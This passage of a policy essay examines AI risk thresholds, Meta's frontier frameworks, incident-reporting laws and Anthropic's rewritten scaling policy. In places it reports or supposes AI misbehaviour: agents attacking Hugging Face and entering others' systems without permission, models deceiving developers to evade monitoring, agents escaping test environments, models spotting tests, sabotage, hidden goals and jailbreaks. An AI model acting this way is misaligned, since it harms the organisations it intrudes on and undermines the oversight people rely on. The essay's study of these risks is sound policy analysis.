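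The calculation also depends on the baseline, which is what the company assumes would happen without its model. Koessler and colleagues would normally measure the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. They warn against including models that competitors are expected to release in this baseline. If every company did so, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others were about to do the same.

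Koessler and colleagues also don't want risk estimates to decide anything alone. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto a release. A company could find that a capability threshold allows too much risk by its own estimate and still keep the threshold, because the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is a sensible way to treat a poor estimate, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that a limit set in advance was supposed to remove. Such an exception is easier to accept if someone other than the company makes it, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits.

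### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested how widely experts share these views. The researchers, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and other institutions. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

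| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place, it should pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
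| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

The experts broadly agreed with Koessler and colleagues that risk estimates should inform decisions, and on average they were neutral about letting those estimates determine decisions. They were much less enthusiastic about using risk to set capability thresholds, the use Koessler and colleagues recommended most strongly. Participants from the private sector gave an average rating of −0.08 to a related statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

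Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions because they consider capability tests significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. The experts saw problems with both. They gave a score of 1.23 to the statement that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and 1.21 to the statement that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. These scores measure how widely people recognise a problem, so they don't show that the two problems are equally serious.

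Participants strongly opposed letting AI companies set the thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants about this, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were suitable. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal for risk thresholds, so the survey is not an independent check on it.

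### Meta's intolerable outcomes

A scenario threshold focuses on harm without requiring anyone to estimate how often attacks will happen. Meta (2025) built its first framework this way. It began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated break-in of a large corporate network protected by the best available security practices. It then described a threat scenario that could lead to this outcome, in which an AI system carries out every step of the attack, from entering the network to stealing the victim's most valuable secrets, quickly or for much less than criminals charge for the service. Finally, Meta listed the enabling capabilities that a model would need, such as the ability to solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional can.

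If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would rate the model Critical and stop developing it. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario was High, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. A model that gave less uplift was Moderate, and Meta could release it.

Meta gave two reasons for starting with outcomes. The outcomes people want to prevent change more slowly than AI capabilities, so thresholds based on them should last longer. The method also avoids treating a capability as dangerous when it has many good uses and would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Meta did not quantify significant uplift because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Senior staff made the final assessment.

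The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that Meta's threshold required a model to have all the enabling capabilities, so a model that helped with only one important step would not meet it. Meta reasoned that if a model can't enable an essential part of the attack, that part remains a barrier. This is true if nobody can get past the barrier without the model, but some attackers may be able to. In the five-step example, a model that makes one step certain to succeed and doesn't help with the other four raises the overall chance of success from 0.1 percent to 0.39 percent. That adds 29 expected deaths a year, about two-thirds as many as a model would add by raising the chance of success at each step from 25 to 35 percent.

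The objection is stronger against Meta's rule for stopping development than against its rule for release. A model that greatly helped with one key step should still have counted as High, provided Meta's tests picked it up. But Meta first tested for all the enabling capabilities together, and it tested whether a model could uniquely enable the scenario only if the model had them all. Even if those further tests showed that it could, development might not have stopped for long. Meta planned to pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again, so Meta could move the threshold after a model had reached it.

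The word "uniquely" caused a separate problem because, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out, a model might not count as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. This problem gets worse as the number of strong models grows. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that without this model and one other new American release, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. When so many models have similar abilities, hardly any of them can be the only one that enables an attack, so on a literal reading a developer could release a dangerous model as long as somebody else had released one first.

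A critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, also found the threshold for cyberattacks very high. Many organisations don't follow the best security practices, so a model could do great damage without being able to defeat those practices.

### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with a version that Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* answers most of these objections.

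| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model uniquely enable a scenario? | Could the model substantially contribute to a scenario? |
| What counts as a new danger | An outcome that existing tools and resources can't produce | An outcome that existing tools and resources can't produce without general-purpose AI |
| Network in the main hacking scenario | Fully patched, with the best security practices | Security typical of that kind of network |
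| Areas covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control over AI |
| Response to a Critical model | Stop development if safeguards can't reduce the risk | Continue development only if safeguards bring the risk to an acceptable level |

The second row matters most for the problem of rival models. Meta now compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, so a danger still counts even if a competitor has already released a model that poses it. A model can become Critical in two ways, and only one still uses the phrase "uniquely enable". The other applies when continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, even before release. The wording of the response is softer because Meta removed "stop development", but a developer that can't meet the new condition would still have to stop.

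The new test is also easier to trigger. The 2025 definition of High required a model to provide significant uplift. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates Muse Spark Contemplating, like the original Muse Spark, as High before safeguards because Meta could not rule out that a public release without them would materially contribute to one of its scenarios. After checking its safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) had already concluded that safeguards made the original model acceptable for release in the Meta AI product.

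To apply the scenarios, Meta still has to test capabilities. In cybersecurity it begins with simple hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. If the model has at least a 75 percent chance of solving the exercises in any one category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the deployment until it has run harder tests. In one of these, Meta checks whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back, which largely answers the complaint about requiring every capability. Meta does not convert these test scores into a likelihood of harm.

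Capability and scenario thresholds therefore differ less in practice than in theory. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that developers' biological thresholds, of either kind, typically depend with slight variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. A scenario mainly helps a developer choose which capabilities to test and explain why a given score matters.

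Meta's method also limits which harms can trigger a response. Both versions of its framework include only outcomes whose catastrophic effects are immediate or infeasible to remedy. For harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair, Meta relies on its other safety processes.

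## The case for acting on harm that has occurred

Setting a threshold on capability, scenarios or risk requires predicting how a model might cause harm. Supporters of realised-harm triggers accept that the response comes too late for the first victims. They argue that harm is much easier to observe than danger, and that strict rules against a danger that never arrives also cause harm.

### The argument for waiting

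Warnings about AI have sometimes been wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. When the company released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Governments have made similar mistakes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals. Court rulings and government decisions lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

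Tests before release can mislead too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

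"AI as Normal Technology" argues for patience mainly on the grounds that AI can change society only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, which took decades with electricity. If AI spreads as slowly, regulators will have time to notice and correct problems. The paper cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker is an if-then rule, and regulators could set it using data from a real crash.

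Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing restrictions on estimates of catastrophic risk. Like Karnofsky, they note that there are no past cases to count. They add that there is no precise model to calculate from, so forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

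Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a related position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Their central demand, as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), was that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

Most of these writers also want governments to act before harm occurs. Bommasani's group called for evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, before any disaster happens. Examples include helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology. The two also support early warning systems and accept precaution when the justification is strong enough.

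Narayanan and Kapoor add in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. A terrorist can use a new model on the day it comes out, so the argument from slow adoption is weaker where the harm could be worst. Society would then depend on resilience, which they acknowledge governments have done little to build.

### Investigation, recall and liability

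Once someone has reported a harm, investigators have to work out whether an AI model caused it. They need the developer's records, and without legal powers they see only what the developer allows. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside researchers who studied the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

If a model caused the harm, a developer that runs it on its own computers can fix it or switch it off for everyone, but one that has published the weights can't recall the copies. Waiting for harm is therefore riskier with an open-weight model, because people can keep misusing it after it is known to be dangerous.

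Courts can also make a developer pay for the damage. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful before any harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than advance controls do, but they warn that causation is often uncertain and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Liability also gives too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of the cost.

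### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines this as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
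- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

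The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law that covers incident reporting. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice adds deadlines.

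| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
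| How soon | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay. Under the code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
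| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |

These duties give governments information, but they don't oblige a developer to pause anything. The public will learn less than officials, because both states exempt the reports from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

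The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, its automated monitor classed the danger described in *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. Of the four kinds of incident in the state laws, only deception by a model can be a hazard in this sense, because the other three require harm.

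### When the evidence doesn't come by itself

Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence before strict rules. Casper and colleagues reply that governments may never get that evidence unless they first make companies produce it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down known dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm continued.

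Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed company ties. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the article's advice with care, but they don't show that the advice is wrong.

More usefully, the reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. For process rules, they think poor understanding is a reason to act sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections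 and incident reporting.

The two sides mostly agree on these measures. In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues, including Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma because it generates evidence for later policy.

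An if-then commitment combines a process rule, the promise to test a model, with a substantive rule, the promise to pause if the test goes badly. Casper and colleagues' argument supports the testing but doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough for a pause. The answer depends partly on how much anyone could learn by waiting, which varies greatly with how often the harm occurs.

### What a few quiet years can prove

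Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year and that years are independent. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that a quiet period leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After three years without an incident, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the annual risk is 63 percent. Even if the annual risk were 50 percent, there would be a one in eight chance of three years without an incident, which is too high to rule out that risk at 95 percent confidence. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes about 300 years without an incident.

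| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability not excluded | Chance of a record this good if the true annual risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 300 | 1% | Practically zero |

The actual risk could be far lower than 63 percent, but three quiet years provide little evidence about whether it is 10 percent a year or 1 percent. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 43 percent instead of 50.

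Even 300 years of data would be less useful than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes constant risk. Developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with last year's models is only indirect evidence about this year's. The short clean record that Google's 2025 framework accepts as a reason for weaker security is therefore weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

### Harms that happen often

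The same arithmetic favours waiting when harm is frequent. Suppose a country's banks record 1,000 cases of a certain fraud each month, and the number rises to 1,200 after the release of a new model. If the cases are independent, chance alone would seldom move the monthly figure by more than about 90, so one month is enough to show that something has changed. At $2,000 each, the 200 extra cases cost $400,000. Banks can then tighten their checks and see within another month whether that helped.

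If fraud rises, someone still has to find out whether an AI model caused the rise. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Someone would therefore have to collect those data before a trigger based on actual harm from fraud could work.

Routine cyberattacks also suit this approach. The early internet had worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next, and for a time a 15-year-old could bring down a large shopping site. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. The transition was painful, but defenders learned from each attack, and most of the internet kept working.

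But cyberattacks vary far more in size than ordinary frauds. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost as much as five million of the frauds in the example. A regulator that tracked only the average loss from routine attacks would have had little warning of it. Frequent small losses help predict future losses of the same kind, but they are a poor guide to rare attacks that hit thousands of organisations through a single shared flaw.

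### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but caused little or no harm. Near misses are real events and happen more often than disasters, so they seem to offer the benefits of waiting for evidence without most of the harm.

The space shuttle shows how much near misses can add. Casper and colleagues note that *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing a crew, but that was too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 12 percent. Investigators learned much more from the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission found signs of heat damage to their rubber seals after four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, and after every colder one. *Challenger* took off in colder weather than any flight before it,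 and a seal failed. Managers had seen the earlier damage but had come to treat it as acceptable because nothing worse had followed.

Counting near misses is not enough by itself to lower the upper limit on catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from their test environment 20 times a year, and none of the 60 escapes in three years leads to a catastrophe. By the earlier formula, the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe could still be as high as 4.9 percent. At 20 escapes a year, the annual risk could then be as high as 63 percent, the same limit as for three years with no catastrophes and no near misses.

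To do better, the developer has to learn what stopped each escape from getting worse. If a monitoring system was the last barrier, engineers can test it separately. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, that it fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. With 20 escapes a year, the annual risk would then be at most 2 percent. Establishing the same limit by waiting would take almost 150 years without a catastrophe. But the trials must resemble real escapes, which is hard to ensure because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

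Near misses are also misleading if they have different causes from the disaster. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every serious workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of such accidents. Preventing falls from ladders doesn't make an explosion less likely. Similarly, counting offensive chatbot replies doesn't help estimate the danger of a biological attack.

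Reporting rules affect whether anyone outside the company hears about a near miss. At a hearing in August 2026, a California official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local found that the law also did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The EU code's deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits such cases better. Two weeks after the hearing, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, wanted California to toughen it. A near miss can therefore change minds, but the public depended on the company to disclose this one.

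Near misses are most useful as a substitute for evidence from actual disasters when the risk is that an AI agent evades its developer's control. The developer can record every attempt, the minor cases may follow the same path as a serious one, and engineers can test the barriers that remain. Near misses are less reliable evidence for cyberattacks, because victims may not know that an attacker used AI. For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is a plot that failed or that the police stopped. Such plots are rare and secret, and an attacker who fails once may succeed the next time, so a developer can't wait for a series of them before testing what its model can do.

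## The case for public goals in place of binding triggers

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central commitment of its 2023 policy, a promise to pause. Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had joined the company full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for the change a month later. He argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company reduces more risk by publishing goals it can reach than by binding itself to stop. He did not think that the risk from existing models was high, or that any recent event had forced the change.

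### What the earlier versions promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic could get out of this commitment by amending the policy or by using a clause about competitors. In 2023 that clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Under the broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and urge the US government to act.

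Anthropic had also loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer in its tests, after acknowledging that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, which the few employees able to steal the weights would hardly affect. Anthropic gave reasons for the other two changes as well, but all three made the policy easier to comply with.

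### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
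| Novel types of weapon | Extend those safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
| AI able to sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
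| Automated research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, better red-teaming | A strong argument that neither leading states nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

Anthropic expects its plan to meet the industry standard for known weapons, but for novel weapons and automated research the plan falls well short of what it recommends. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors didn't match them. GovAI says it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

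Two kinds of public document replace the old promise. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. The goals aren't hard commitments, but the company says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't reach it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders it pays to find them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can see the target, the deadline and the reported result. However, the goal covers only how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, so the company could meet it while its safeguards were still too weak for the model. Another early goal was only to launch some security research projects. A newer goal is to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development,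 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The other document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight claims about the danger that the company's models have harmful goals of their own. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive goals of this kind that nobody has noticed. If one did, the company thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways Anthropic's argument could fail, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

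A Risk Report needs outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees almost everything, may have no financial interest in the company and publishes its findings. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic set this requirement so late because it had almost no experience with such reviews. A reviewer could also criticise the company unfairly, and Anthropic could not easily respond without revealing secrets. Anthropic planned to arrange voluntary reviews sooner.

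### When Anthropic would still delay

The rewritten policy promises a delay only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
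- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until, as far as it can tell, it reduces risk at least as much as they do.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

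Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe, or when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which Anthropic expects will often be the case. The promises also wouldn't require a delay for a model that could help create a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research, however weak its safeguards were.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February without changing these two promises. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can still pause in other circumstances. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons to require less potential harm but more capability. The threshold had covered significant help with weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. It now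 covers models that can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons about as destructive as Covid-19 or worse.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and revised the automated-research threshold for the second time since February. AI tools that triple the speed of research don't count as the dramatic acceleration in the threshold if research would otherwise have slowed to a third of its former pace, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and concedes that this has been hard to define. The July version also no longer requires that everyone with regular clearance see the full Risk Reports, only that at least 200 employees do.

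Now that Anthropic has determined it has met the automated-research threshold, whether it has promised to delay future models probably depends on how it judges its competitors.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good by pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons advice than it otherwise would have. Many teams with other priorities did this work because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly set the goal. In his view, the prospect of embarrassment is a strong incentive even without the threat of having to stop training.

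Making models harder to jailbreak was ambitious but achievable, unlike the next level of safeguards. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed groups, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where he would get a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

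A fixed promise can also direct effort to the wrong place. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights, which he had encouraged, led it to neglect ordinary security measures that help against many kinds of attack. He now thinks such promises are harder to get right than he had believed, because AI changes quickly and a company can't easily move people to more useful work once it has committed.

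He also believes that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would greatly harm the company and, he thought, do little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

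Karnofsky's last argument is that a company may become unable to show that risk is low well before it can show that risk is high. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave novices little help with biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky expects such gaps to last a long time. A company that paused during one would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would carry on. He accepts that a company could sometimes be right to pause on its own, and has described such circumstances in a private document, but he isn't confident enough to turn them into a rule.

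Some of this is consistent with what he wrote in 2024, when he already expected companies to revise their policies often, suggested an escape clause for competition and looked to governments for enforcement. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. But in his 2024 example, a developer whose safeguards were not ready in time would neither release nor keep the model. He had worked out those safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, and he now thinks a company should base its own obligations on what it can achieve. He says he overestimated how much tests would reveal and how willing governments would be to act, and didn't expect people to treat the policies as hard commitments that were very difficult to change.

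### Was the old policy a promise?

On any ordinary reading, Anthropic had committed to pause, although the commitment came with an escape clause and a right to amend it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. GovAI adds that the company failed to correct it.

Anthropic employees also encouraged the belief that the policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls in the comments on Karnofsky's post that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not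 have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing where the policy set its thresholds and never claimed they wouldn't change.

Habryka compares this to a website operator that assures a user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The user reasonably relied on that assurance, so the operator's right to amend the policy doesn't cancel the promise. The comparison is less fair to Anthropic on timing, because the company announced its change before it had declared any model past the thresholds that would have forced it to pause.

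### Did Anthropic break it?

Anthropic changed the policy openly, and the old policy allowed amendments. The dispute is mainly about Anthropic withdrawing its promise, and less about whether it released a model that the old rules prohibited. But Anthropic didn't rely on the 2024 clause about competitors. It concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz points out that the clause applied when another company was first to pass a threshold without proper safeguards, and that Anthropic may now be first.

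The timing also gives critics a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as its tests were becoming unable to show that its models fell below it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year, so the decision about Opus 4.6 is unlikely to explain the rewrite.

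Anthropic therefore appears to have used its right to amend the policy to withdraw its most important promise. Having that right means little to anyone who joined or supported the company because of the promise. Karnofsky suspects these complaints have some truth, but he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who acted on it. Mowshowitz quotes one from Ruben Bloom. According to Bloom, employees said in 2022 not to worry so much because Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI forward. When it later did, they cited the scaling policy as the new reason not to worry. Bloom's account shows how employees used the policy to answer criticism, but it does not show that anyone made a major decision because of it.

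Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise merely because it had made one. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people should hold it accountable for making the promise. If they don't, a company can earn trust by making a promise, then break it with few consequences when it becomes hard to keep.

### Is the new policy better?

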